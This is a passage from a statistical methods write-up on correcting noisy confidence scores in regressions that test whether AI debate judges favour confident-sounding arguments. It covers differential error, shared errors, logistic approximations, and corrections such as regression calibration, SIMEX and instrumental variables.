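So far, adjusting for the score has always moved the weight on quality towards its true value. This is no longer guaranteed if the errors depend on quality. *Differential error* is the term for errors that depend on the truth, quality or verdict of the argument. A language-model rater that marks down false claims makes such errors. Let δ be the amount by which the score rises with quality when true confidence stays the same:

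> W = C + δ × Q + U

The regression already contains Q, so it can separate δ × Q from the rest of the score. The weight on W is still β_C × λ, but the weight on Q has to compensate for the quality inside W:

> bias in the weight on Q = β_C × [r × (1 − λ) − λ × δ]

With δ = 0.4 and the other values as before, the bias is β_C × (0.177 − 0.223), or about −0.05β_C. The adjustment slightly overcorrects, so the judge appears a little worse at recognizing quality than it is.

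A δ of 0.4 is quite possible. Belem, Kelly and colleagues found a 7-point penalty on false statements. If Q is +1 when side A is right and −1 when side B is right, this penalty would raise or lower the score difference by 7 points. If the true confidence difference has a standard deviation of 17.5 points, then δ = 7/17.5 = 0.4.

The table uses the same noise and correlation throughout. Without any adjustment, the bias would be 0.40 of β_C.

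| δ | Bias in the weight on quality, as a share of β_C | Effect of adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.51 | Makes the bias worse |
| −0.4 | 0.40 | Changes nothing |
| −0.2 | 0.29 | Removes about a quarter |
| 0 | 0.18 | Removes 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | Removes most of it |
| 0.32 | 0.00 | Removes all of it, by luck |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | Slightly overcorrects |
| 0.8 | −0.27 | Strongly overcorrects |

A negative δ means better arguments get lower confidence scores than their tone deserves. A word list could cause this by counting "if" and "about" as hedges, because careful debaters state conditions and give approximate figures. At δ = −0.4, this error exactly offsets the tendency of better arguments to sound more confident. The score is then unrelated to quality, so adding it leaves the weight on quality unchanged.

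The usual checks can miss differential error. Ratings that are right on average may still be too high for correct arguments and too low for incorrect ones. Agreement between repeated ratings can also mislead, because a reliability estimate based on it counts any argument quality reflected in the score as signal. At δ = 0.4, the apparent reliability would rise from 0.60 to 0.69 even though the score had become a worse measure of confidence.

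Even a small differential error in a real classifier can change a conclusion. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared human toxicity labels for 448,000 news comments with those of Perspective, a widely used classifier. Perspective was 92% accurate but too often labeled comments toxic when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. The correlation between these errors and disclosure was only 0.12. Yet in a logistic regression predicting disclosure from likes and toxicity, replacing the human labels with Perspective's could lead a researcher to miss the direct relationship between likes and disclosure. The number of likes was the same in both analyses, so the distortion came from the toxicity labels.

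### Markers that the score misses

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still leave out part of what makes an argument sound confident. Suppose that true confidence is the sum of M, which a word list counts without error, and H, which it misses. M might include "undoubtedly", while H includes forceful verbs such as "wrecked". Each part rises with quality, M by m and H by h, with m + h = r. If M and H are otherwise unrelated, adjusting for M removes the bias that comes through M and leaves all the rest:

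> bias in the weight on Q = β_C × h

If r = 0.4 comes equally from both parts, the adjustment reduces the bias from 0.40β_C to 0.20β_C. If better arguments use more forceful verbs but no more of the listed markers, h is 0.4 and the adjustment removes none of the bias. The repeatability of the count does not indicate which case applies.

The bias is larger if debaters substitute one kind of marker for the other. Suppose that, among arguments of equal quality, each extra unit of M goes with half a unit less of H. The regression estimate for M is then only half the true effect, and the bias is 0.30 of β_C instead of 0.20. Training could produce this pattern, for example if debaters penalized for using listed boosters learned to express certainty in other ways.

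A regression can also be biased because it assumes the wrong shape for an effect. In some simulations, Song and Hong gave the confounder a curved effect and fitted a model that corrected for measurement error but assumed a straight-line effect. The model overestimated the true effect of 0.30 by about 0.15, and increasing the reliability from 0.63 to 0.93 made no difference. A straight-line adjustment could fail in the same way for a judge that prefers plain statements to both hedges and boosters, however accurate the confidence score is.

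### Errors shared with the judge

The noise in W is harmful in a different way if the judge responds to it too, as in the earlier example of a rater and a judge that both favor numbered steps. If the judge gives this error a weight of g, the results become:

> weight on W = β_C × λ + g × (1 − λ)
>
> bias in the weight on Q = r × (1 − λ) × (β_C − g)

If a judge ignores tone (β_C = 0) but has g = 0.5, the score still gets a weight of 0.22, which looks like confidence bias, and adjusting for it makes the weight on quality about 0.09 too low. Canen and Enamorado show more generally that when errors in a score are related to the unexplained part of the outcome, the score's coefficient may be too large or too small, or may even have the wrong sign.

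If g equals β_C, the bias in the weight on quality disappears, because the judge is responding to the score itself, errors included. A crude judge might do this if it reacted to the word "unclear" wherever it appeared, just as a word list counts every occurrence. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) describes the medical equivalent, in which doctors choose treatments from a recorded value that contains errors. Adjusting for the recorded value is then enough, because the true value did not influence their choice. A capable judge reads whole sentences, so an analyst shouldn't count on this exception.

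Language models share errors, but the evidence conflicts on how much it helps to choose models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. The second result is more relevant here because it concerns models judging answers, while the main analysis in the first used multiple-choice questions. Neither study examined confidence ratings. The earlier check compares judge-rater pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, so it can't reveal an error that all the models share.

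### Random and structured errors compared

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a case in which less accurate labels gave a better estimate. In the simulation, a researcher used AI to find adverse drug reactions in 10,000 patient records, and the drug's true effect was 1.0 in log-odds.

| Annotator | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
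| 2 | Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients and 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients and 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The random annotator made more than twice as many errors as either of the others, but its estimate was the closest to 1.0. Random flips bring the reaction rates of treated and untreated patients closer together, which shrinks the estimate. The second annotator missed reactions mostly among treated patients, which made the drug look safer, while the third missed them among untreated patients, which made it look more dangerous. The size of the gap depends on the error rates that Yang and Wang chose, and the third annotator's estimate was off by only slightly more than the random annotator's (0.43 against 0.38).

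These errors are in the outcome, but a confidence score is a covariate, so the figures don't apply to the verdict regression. The truth regression used to test for overweighting is a closer parallel if a language model labels which side is right, because the errors would again be in the outcome. If that model tends to believe confident arguments, its labels would make confidence look like better evidence than it is, which could hide a judge's overweighting.

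Yang and Wang also had eight language models grade students' essays from a trial of a reading program. The program's estimated effect was 0.44 using human grades and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 using the models' grades. The model whose grades correlated most strongly with the human grades (0.73) gave a fairly modest effect, while the model that gave the largest effect had a correlation of 0.65. An analyst choosing between confidence scorers should therefore check whether each scorer's errors differ between correct and incorrect arguments, as well as how closely its scores match human ratings overall.

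### What changes in a logistic regression

Most judges give a verdict instead of a probability, so the analyst has to use logistic regression. Yang, McFowland and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables*, note that a logistic model is equivalent to a linear model of a hidden quantity. In a debate, that quantity would be the judge's leaning, and the verdict records only which side the judge favors. The linear results therefore carry over approximately, with one complication.

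In a linear regression, the part of true confidence that the score misses just adds to the random variation. In a logistic regression, extra random variation also pulls all the weights towards zero. If v is the variance of true confidence that remains once the analyst knows Q and W, a standard approximation divides every weight by:

> √(1 + 0.35 × β_C² × v)

In the running example, v = 0.84 × 0.44 = 0.37. With β_C = 0.5, the weights shrink by less than 2%, so the estimated weight on quality is about 0.87 instead of 0.89. With β_C = 2, they shrink by about 19%, and the linear formulas are no longer reliable.

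One condition for using the linear approximation is that β_C² × v should be small, for example below 0.5 (*Causal Covariate Selection for the Imputation-based Regression Calibration Method*, 2023), which here means a β_C below about 1.2. Simulations in *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) are consistent with this. With a reliability of 0.5, a correction based on the linear approximation was unbiased when the true log-odds effect was 0.5, but its estimates were too low when the effect was 2. If a hedge changes confidence by about one standard deviation, the approximation should be good for GPT-4o's penalty on hedges in EMBER (about 0.6) and doubtful for Llama 3 8B's (about 1.3).

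Some results remain exact. If the judge ignores confidence, purely random errors in the score don't bias the weight on quality. For any k, subtracting k times the score from the judge's log-odds leaves a response of β_C − k to true confidence and adds noise of −k × U. But the fitted k is now only approximately β_C × λ. The 44% figure is also approximate, as are the values of δ at which the adjustment removes the bias or begins to overcorrect.

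The assumption that the noise is independent of true confidence also holds only approximately for ratings from 0 to 100. A rater can't overrate an argument that deserves 100, so errors near the top of the scale tend to be downward, and two very confident debaters may get nearly identical scores. An analyst can test how much this matters by simulating debates with a known β_C, adding errors like those in a sample of human-rated arguments, and fitting the same logistic regression to the simulated verdicts.

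## Correcting the regression for a noisy confidence score

To correct the verdict regression, an analyst needs information about the confidence score's errors. Human ratings, a second score or deliberate changes to the arguments can provide this information. In the running example, the score difference has a reliability of 0.6, and quality has a correlation of 0.4 with true confidence. The true weights are β_Q = 0.8 and β_C = 0.5, but the uncorrected regression estimates them as 0.889 and 0.279.

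No published study appears to have corrected a confidence score in judged debates for measurement error, so the evidence comes from other fields. The nearest debate study is *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), which used 6,925 debates in which three copies of a model discussed multiple-choice questions. It compared how readily each model changes its answer under pressure with how often debate turned a correct majority into a wrong one. The rank correlation across 14 models was 0.86, and 0.84 in a version that allowed for measurement error. But these debates had no judge, and the noisy measure was a rate of changed answers, not expressed confidence.

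### Calibrating the score against human ratings

Regression calibration replaces the score with the best available guess of true confidence. It needs human ratings for a subset of the debates.

1. Choose a few hundred debates at random and have people rate how sure each side sounds.
2. In those debates, fit a regression that predicts the difference between the two sides' human ratings from the score difference and every other covariate in the verdict regression.
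3. Use this regression to predict the confidence difference in all the debates, and enter the prediction in the verdict regression in place of the score.
4. Repeat the whole procedure on resampled debates, so that the standard errors include the uncertainty of the calibration.

In the running example, the second step gives:

> predicted confidence = 0.177 × Q + 0.557 × W

With this prediction in place of W, a linear regression of the verdict recovers the true weights, 0.8 and 0.5. The second step needs the other covariates. If the analyst predicted the human ratings from the score alone, the prediction would be 0.6 × W, which only rescales the score, so the weight on quality would stay at 0.889.

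An analyst can also correct a regression that is already finished. Sondhi (2026) developed this method in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* for survival studies in which one company extracts patient data with AI and another team analyzes them. The second team needs only the calibration coefficients, not the hand-checked records. In the example, β_C is 0.279 / 0.557 = 0.50, and β_Q is 0.889 − 0.177 × 0.50 = 0.80. Developers of a confidence scorer could publish its calibration coefficients, but these would suit only debates similar to the ones the developers rated. Ordinary accuracy figures can't replace the coefficients because, as Sondhi points out, two extraction systems with the same precision and recall can bias a regression by different amounts.

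Calibration also handles errors that depend on quality. Suppose a language-model rater underrates the confidence of false claims, with δ = 0.4 as before. The calibration regression then gives quality a weight of −0.046 instead of 0.177, and the verdict regression still returns 0.8 and 0.5. This works only if the human raters don't do the same, so nobody should tell them which side is right.

### How noisy human ratings enter

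Human ratings are noisy, but here they are the outcome of the calibration regression, where random noise averages out. It makes the calibration less precise without biasing it. If one person's rating has an error variance of s², each of n debates gets m ratings, and true confidence has a variance of 1, the standard error of the 0.557 is about:

> √[(0.37 + s² / m) / (1.51 × n)]

The 0.37 is the variance in true confidence that quality and the score can't predict, and 1.51 is the variance of the score among debates of equal quality. With s² = 1 and 300 debates rated once each, the standard error is 0.055. Rating every debate a second time lowers it to 0.044, while rating 300 more debates once each lowers it to 0.039. Spreading a fixed number of ratings over more debates is therefore better.

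Repeated ratings are essential if the human ratings themselves are the covariate, because we can then estimate the noise to correct for from the disagreement between raters. If the difference between two people's ratings of the same debate has a variance of 2.67, each rating has an error variance of half that, 1.33, and their average has an error variance of 0.67. The running example has the same noise, so using these averages without a correction would also leave 44% of the bias.

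Some popular methods treat the human label as the truth. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) explains that design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference make no assumptions about the AI's errors but require high-quality labels. With one noisy rating per debate, these methods would reproduce the bias that noisy ratings cause. Analysts should also check which variable's errors their software corrects. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists one R package, ipd, as correcting errors in the outcome, which wouldn't help when the errors are in a covariate.

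Regression calibration fails when the judge responds to the score's errors. In the earlier example of a judge that ignores tone but shares the rater's errors, calibration raises the estimate of β_C from 0.22 to 0.40, although the true value is zero. To check for this, the analyst can collect many ratings per debate for a smaller set of debates, then predict the score from the average rating, quality and the verdict. If the verdict still helps predict the score, the judge and the scorer probably share errors. One or two ratings per debate would make the test misleading, because the verdict would also reflect confidence that the ratings had missed.

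The method is only approximate in a logistic regression, though the approximation is good when β_C is around 0.5.

### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) needs only an estimate of the score's error variance, which can come from repeated ratings or a rated subset. The analyst adds increasing amounts of simulated noise to the score, records how the coefficients change, and extrapolates them back to what they would be if the score had no error.

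1. Add random noise to the score, with a variance equal to its existing error variance (0.667 in the example), and refit the verdict regression. Do this many times and average the coefficients.
2. Repeat with twice as much added variance.
3. Fit a curve through the coefficients at 0, 1 and 2 added units, and extend it to −1, where the score would have no error.

The weight on the score is 0.557 of β_C with no added noise, 0.387 with one unit and 0.296 with two. A quadratic curve through these points gives:

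> 3 × 0.557 − 3 × 0.387 + 0.296 = 0.81

The corrected weight is therefore 81% of β_C. The bias in the weight on quality falls from 0.177β_C to about 0.076β_C, so the estimate is 0.84, still a little above the true 0.8.

The remaining bias comes from the shape of the curve. In a linear regression, the coefficients follow 1.26 / (2.26 + added units) exactly, which gives 1.00 at −1. But with few debates, the coefficients are uncertain, and the fitted denominator can come close to zero and produce implausibly large estimates. It makes sense to try both curves and distrust the result if they disagree badly.

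SIMEX also depends on the error variance the analyst supplies. If the analyst assumed a reliability of 0.8, the supplied error variance would be half the true value, and even a perfect extrapolation would recover only 72% of β_C.

Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, applied SIMEX to a language-model judge's scores to learn which features of a research interview answer predict how much it contributes to the study's findings. GPT-5.4 rated 16,940 answers from 343 interviews on seven characteristics and on their contribution to the published results. The regression also included three computed measures, such as length. They added noise to the ratings according to the ratings' reliability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and used 500 bootstrap samples for the standard errors.

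The coefficient for relevance to the research question, already the largest, rose from 0.922 to 1.320. Clarity had almost no effect before or after the correction. Three weaker predictors lost statistical significance, and the coefficient for spontaneity fell from 0.093 to 0.002. These predictors' coefficients had probably included some of the effect of relevance, just as the weight on quality includes some of the effect of confidence. Correcting for measurement error can therefore shrink some coefficients while raising others.

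The corrected estimates may still be wrong. The researchers checked reliability on 100 excerpts chosen so that each rating was about equally common. Ratings probably vary less in the full collection, which would make them less reliable than the check suggested and the correction too small. SIMEX could also have enlarged a false relationship, because GPT-5.4 rated both the predictors and the outcome and may have made related mistakes in both.

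### Using a second score as an instrument

A second confidence score can correct the first without any human ratings, provided that the two make unrelated errors. Suppose that W₁ comes from a language-model rater and W₂ from a word list:

> W₁ = C + U₁
>
> W₂ = C + U₂

The second score acts as an instrumental variable, which is a variable related to true confidence but not to the first score's errors or to anything else that affects the verdict. The analyst first predicts W₁ from W₂ and the other covariates, then uses the prediction in the verdict regression. In a linear regression, the resulting weight on confidence is a ratio of two covariances among debates of equal quality:

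> estimate = cov(Y, W₂) / cov(W₁, W₂)

The judge's log-odds include the term β_C × C, and C has a variance of 0.84 among debates of equal quality. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the judge, the estimate's numerator is 0.84β_C and its denominator is 0.84, so the estimate equals β_C. The uncorrected regression divides the same numerator by the variance of W₁, which is 1.51 because it includes the noise.

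If the two errors have a covariance of κ, it enters the denominator:

> estimate = β_C × 0.84 / (0.84 + κ)

A word list and a weak rater might both count "unclear" in argument B as a hedge, for example. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, κ is 0.333 and the estimate is 72% of β_C. If they make exactly the same errors, the estimate is 56% of β_C, the same as with no correction.

Studies suggest that model judges often share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average error correlation of 0.21 between pairs of judges, so ten judges provided only as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39, which made its nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. If the errors in two confidence scores were similarly correlated, the second score would recover 86% of β_C at a correlation of 0.21 and 76% at 0.39.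 These figures are only a rough guide for confidence ratings because both studies counted right and wrong answers.

*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) separates errors common to all models from those peculiar to one model or shared by a vendor's models. Adding more models does little about the common errors, and running the same model twice helps even less. The split-sample instruments of Canen and Enamorado need no labeled data, but when the measures come from a pretrained model, the method treats that model's average output as the truth. It therefore corrects for random variation between runs but not for any consistent misreading of hedges.

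*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) gives a worked example from labor economics, using scores for how far AI can assist different occupations. When Claude Sonnet's scores served as an instrument for Claude Haiku's, the estimated effect on wages rose from 0.080 to 0.100. The paper presents this as evidence that the correction worked, but the estimate would also have risen, though by too little, if the models shared some errors. The paper recommends models from the same family because their scores agree more closely (0.77 for Haiku and Sonnet, 0.41 for Haiku and GPT-4o-mini). That advice is risky because some of the closer agreement may come from shared mistakes.

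Unlike calibration and SIMEX, a second score still gives a correct estimate of β_C when the judge shares errors with W₁ but not with W₂, because W₁'s errors don't enter the numerator. So when one scorer is related to the judge, the analyst should use the other as the instrument.

The scale of W₁ also affects the estimate, although the instrument's scale cancels out. If the analyst divides W₁ by its own standard deviation, the estimate will be too large by a factor of √(1 + var U), as Jerzak and Jessee show. In the example that factor is 1.29, so a true β_C of 0.5 would appear as 0.65. If the two scores are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between them is 0.6, and multiplying the estimate by √0.6 brings it back to 0.5.

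Neither SIMEX nor a second score corrects for errors that depend on quality. With δ = 0.4, the uncorrected weight on quality is 0.78, close to the true 0.8 only because two biases nearly cancel. Removing all the random noise eliminates one of these biases, and the estimate falls to 0.60. An analyst who suspects such errors needs human ratings.

### EnsembleIV

*EnsembleIV* (Burtch, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to use scores that share errors. It suits trained scorers that combine many smaller models, such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. One of the smaller models provides the covariate, and the others provide possible instruments.

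The method needs labeled texts that the models didn't see in training. There the analyst can observe each model's errors and calculate how strongly an instrument is related to the errors in the covariate. Subtracting the right amount of the covariate from the instrument removes the relationship. In simplified form:

> new instrument = W₂ − k × W₁, where k = cov(W₂, U₁) / cov(W₁, U₁)

If the two scores' errors have a correlation of 0.5, k is 0.333 / 0.667 = 0.5. The new instrument, W₂ − 0.5 × W₁, is uncorrelated with U₁ but still correlated with true confidence, and it recovers β_C in full.

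The subtraction also removes much of the instrument's useful variation, and none remains if the two scores have identical errors. Burtch and colleagues therefore keep only the instruments that are still strongly related to the covariate. In their tests, the method gave smaller standard errors than regression calibration. But it needs the same kind of human ratings, so it mainly suits an analyst who has already trained an ensemble. It also assumes that the judge doesn't respond to the models' errors.

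### Correcting yes-or-no labels

Some instruments give a label instead of a score, such as whether side A's argument is hedged. An error in a label can't be independent noise, because a hedged argument can only be mislabeled as unhedged and vice versa. The analyst instead needs two error rates from texts that people have labeled: the share of hedged arguments that the classifier misses, m, and the share of unhedged ones that it wrongly flags, f. If p is the true share of hedged arguments, the classifier will flag:

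> q = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction:

> p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose side A is right in every debate, and it hedged in 20% of the debates it won and 40% of those it lost. The true effect of a hedge on its log-odds of winning is −0.98. A classifier that misses 20% of hedged arguments and wrongly flags 10% of the others would report shares of 24% and 38%, so the effect would appear to be only −0.66. The formula corrects 24% to (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20% and 38% to 40%, which brings the estimated effect back to −0.98.

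This correction uses the misclassification matrix, the table of how often each true label receives each observed one. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, let the error rates vary with the outcome and the confounder. In a debate, that means estimating m and f separately for each combination of verdict and correct side. The correction then works even if the classifier errs at different rates on winning and losing arguments, but every combination needs enough labeled examples.

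The correction becomes unreliable as m + f approaches 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. If m is 0.50 and f is 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected share. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried a classifier that didn't use the text, and it made so many errors that they couldn't compute an effect. A corrected share below 0% or above 100% is also a warning that the correction is unreliable.

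Separating arguments into hedged, plain and boosted categories requires a larger matrix. Dias, Motta and Aono (2025), in *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates*, derive one for linear regression and find that the intercept needs its own correction. Their version for several covariates assumes that the covariates are unrelated, so it doesn't suit debates in which confidence and quality rise together.

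Egami and Shin replace the human labels with three or more imperfect ones, for example from different language models. Their method assumes that the labels' errors are independent once the analyst accounts for the true label and features of the text, such as its difficulty. With more than three labels, the analyst can test this assumption. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows the errors to depend on one another in any way, because language models share training data. Without independence, the labels give only a range of possible effects.

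### Correcting many text features at once

An analyst may want to adjust for dozens of features, including hedges, emotional force and formality, all measured with error. Double machine learning, a common method for adjusting for many features, predicts both the judge's log-odds and the quality difference from the features, then estimates the effect of quality from the residuals.

*Inference on Treatment Effects with Repeatedly Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (Kim and Song, 2026) shows that noise in the features biases this estimate however good the predictions are. The method estimates the effect as the value that makes the two unexplained parts uncorrelated, but with noisy features their covariance at the true effect isn't zero. For a single feature, this covariance is the weight on confidence times the error variance times the slope for predicting quality from confidence, which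 here is 0.5 × 0.667 × 0.4 = 0.13.

The correction needs at least two measurements of every feature, on the same scale and with errors that are unrelated from one measurement to the next. The differences between measurements of the same debate show how large the errors are and how errors in different features are related. The analyst uses these differences to estimate the covariance that the errors add, then subtracts it.

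The correction depends on how errors in different features are correlated. If a rater mistakes emotional force for certainty, its errors in the two features will be correlated. If better arguments are more emotional and the judge responds only to certainty, a correction that treats the errors as unrelated could fail to remove any of the bias.

In simulations with fewer features than observations, the corrected 95% confidence intervals included the true effect 92% to 95% of the time. Kim and Song also added artificial noise to data from an online labor market, and their correction removed 62% to 89% of the average shift that the noise caused in the estimate. They chose the noise themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the method corrects a real rater's errors. The correction doesn't remove an error that appears in every measurement, because that error cancels out in the differences between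 measurements. The method also assumes a roughly linear model, so it is better suited to judges that report probabilities than to judges that only pick a winner.

### Changing the arguments at random

Instead of correcting a confidence score, an experimenter can avoid using one by randomly assigning hedged, plain or boosted versions of the same argument, much as in the experiments on hedges and boosters. The experimenter knows which version the judge saw, so there is no measurement error to correct. Quality differs between the versions only by chance or because of the edit.

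Such an experiment estimates the average effect of particular edits on a particular judge. It can't show the effect of signs of confidence that the experimenter didn't vary, such as forceful verbs. It also can't show how much tone affected an ordinary debate, because that depends on how confident each side sounded.

An edit can also change how strong a claim is. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They count removing a hedge or adding an intensifier as a change to the strength of the claim, which should affect the verdict. A judge that marks down "undoubtedly" when the evidence is weak may therefore be judging well. Across seven judges, the detection rate was about 12 percentage points lower for changes in strength than for changes in how many situations a claim covered. The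 two kinds of edit differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that a small response to an intensifier isn't always desirable.

If a language model does the editing, it may also fix typos or change the length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. For a hedged argument, the experimenter would ask the model for a confident version, then have it turn that version back into a hedged one, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Side effects such as corrected typos appear in both rewrites and cancel out. The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the effect of tone. If the model adds words when it makes an argument more hedged and cuts them when it makes one more confident, the two rewrites will still differ in length.

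The two approaches can be combined by dividing a random edit's effect on the log-odds by the average change in the confidence score, which gives β_C, as in the earlier example of paired versions. The edit then serves as an instrumental variable, and the score's random errors cancel in the average. But adding "undoubtedly" may raise a word-list score much more than it raises the confidence readers perceive. If the score changed twice as much as perceived confidence, the estimate would be half the true β_C, so people should rate a sample of the edited arguments.

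The analyst can then return to the ordinary debates and include the score in the regression with its weight fixed at that estimate, which should be 0.5 in the running example. In a linear regression, the estimated weight on quality is then 0.8, because random errors in the score no longer affect it, although errors that depend on quality still do.

### Choosing a correction

Regression calibration is the best starting point for most collections of debates, because it corrects for both random errors and errors that depend on quality. If the judge and the scorer may share errors, editing a few hundred arguments at random gives a better estimate of β_C. SIMEX and a second score take less work, but are safe only when there is good reason to think the score's errors are unrelated to quality.

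| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression calibration | Human ratings of a random subset | People don't share the score's errors, and the judge doesn't respond to them | The verdict still predicts the score after accounting for quality and many human ratings |
| SIMEX | The score's error variance | Errors are random and unrelated to quality or the verdict | Different curves give very different answers |
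| Second score as instrument | Two scores for every debate | The scores' errors are unrelated to each other, and the instrument's errors are unrelated to the verdict | A third, unrelated score gives a clearly larger estimate |
| EnsembleIV | An ensemble of models and labeled texts not used in training | Error patterns are the same in labeled and unlabeled debates | The new instrument is barely related to the score |
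| Misclassification matrix | Human labels for each combination of verdict and correct side | Error rates are the same in labeled and unlabeled debates | The two error rates add up to nearly 1, or a corrected share falls outside 0–100% |
| Correction for many features | At least two measurements of every feature | No error appears in all the measurements | The measurements agree with each other but not with people |
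| Random edits | Edited versions of the same arguments | The edits change only tone | People rate the versions as different in quality or naturalness |
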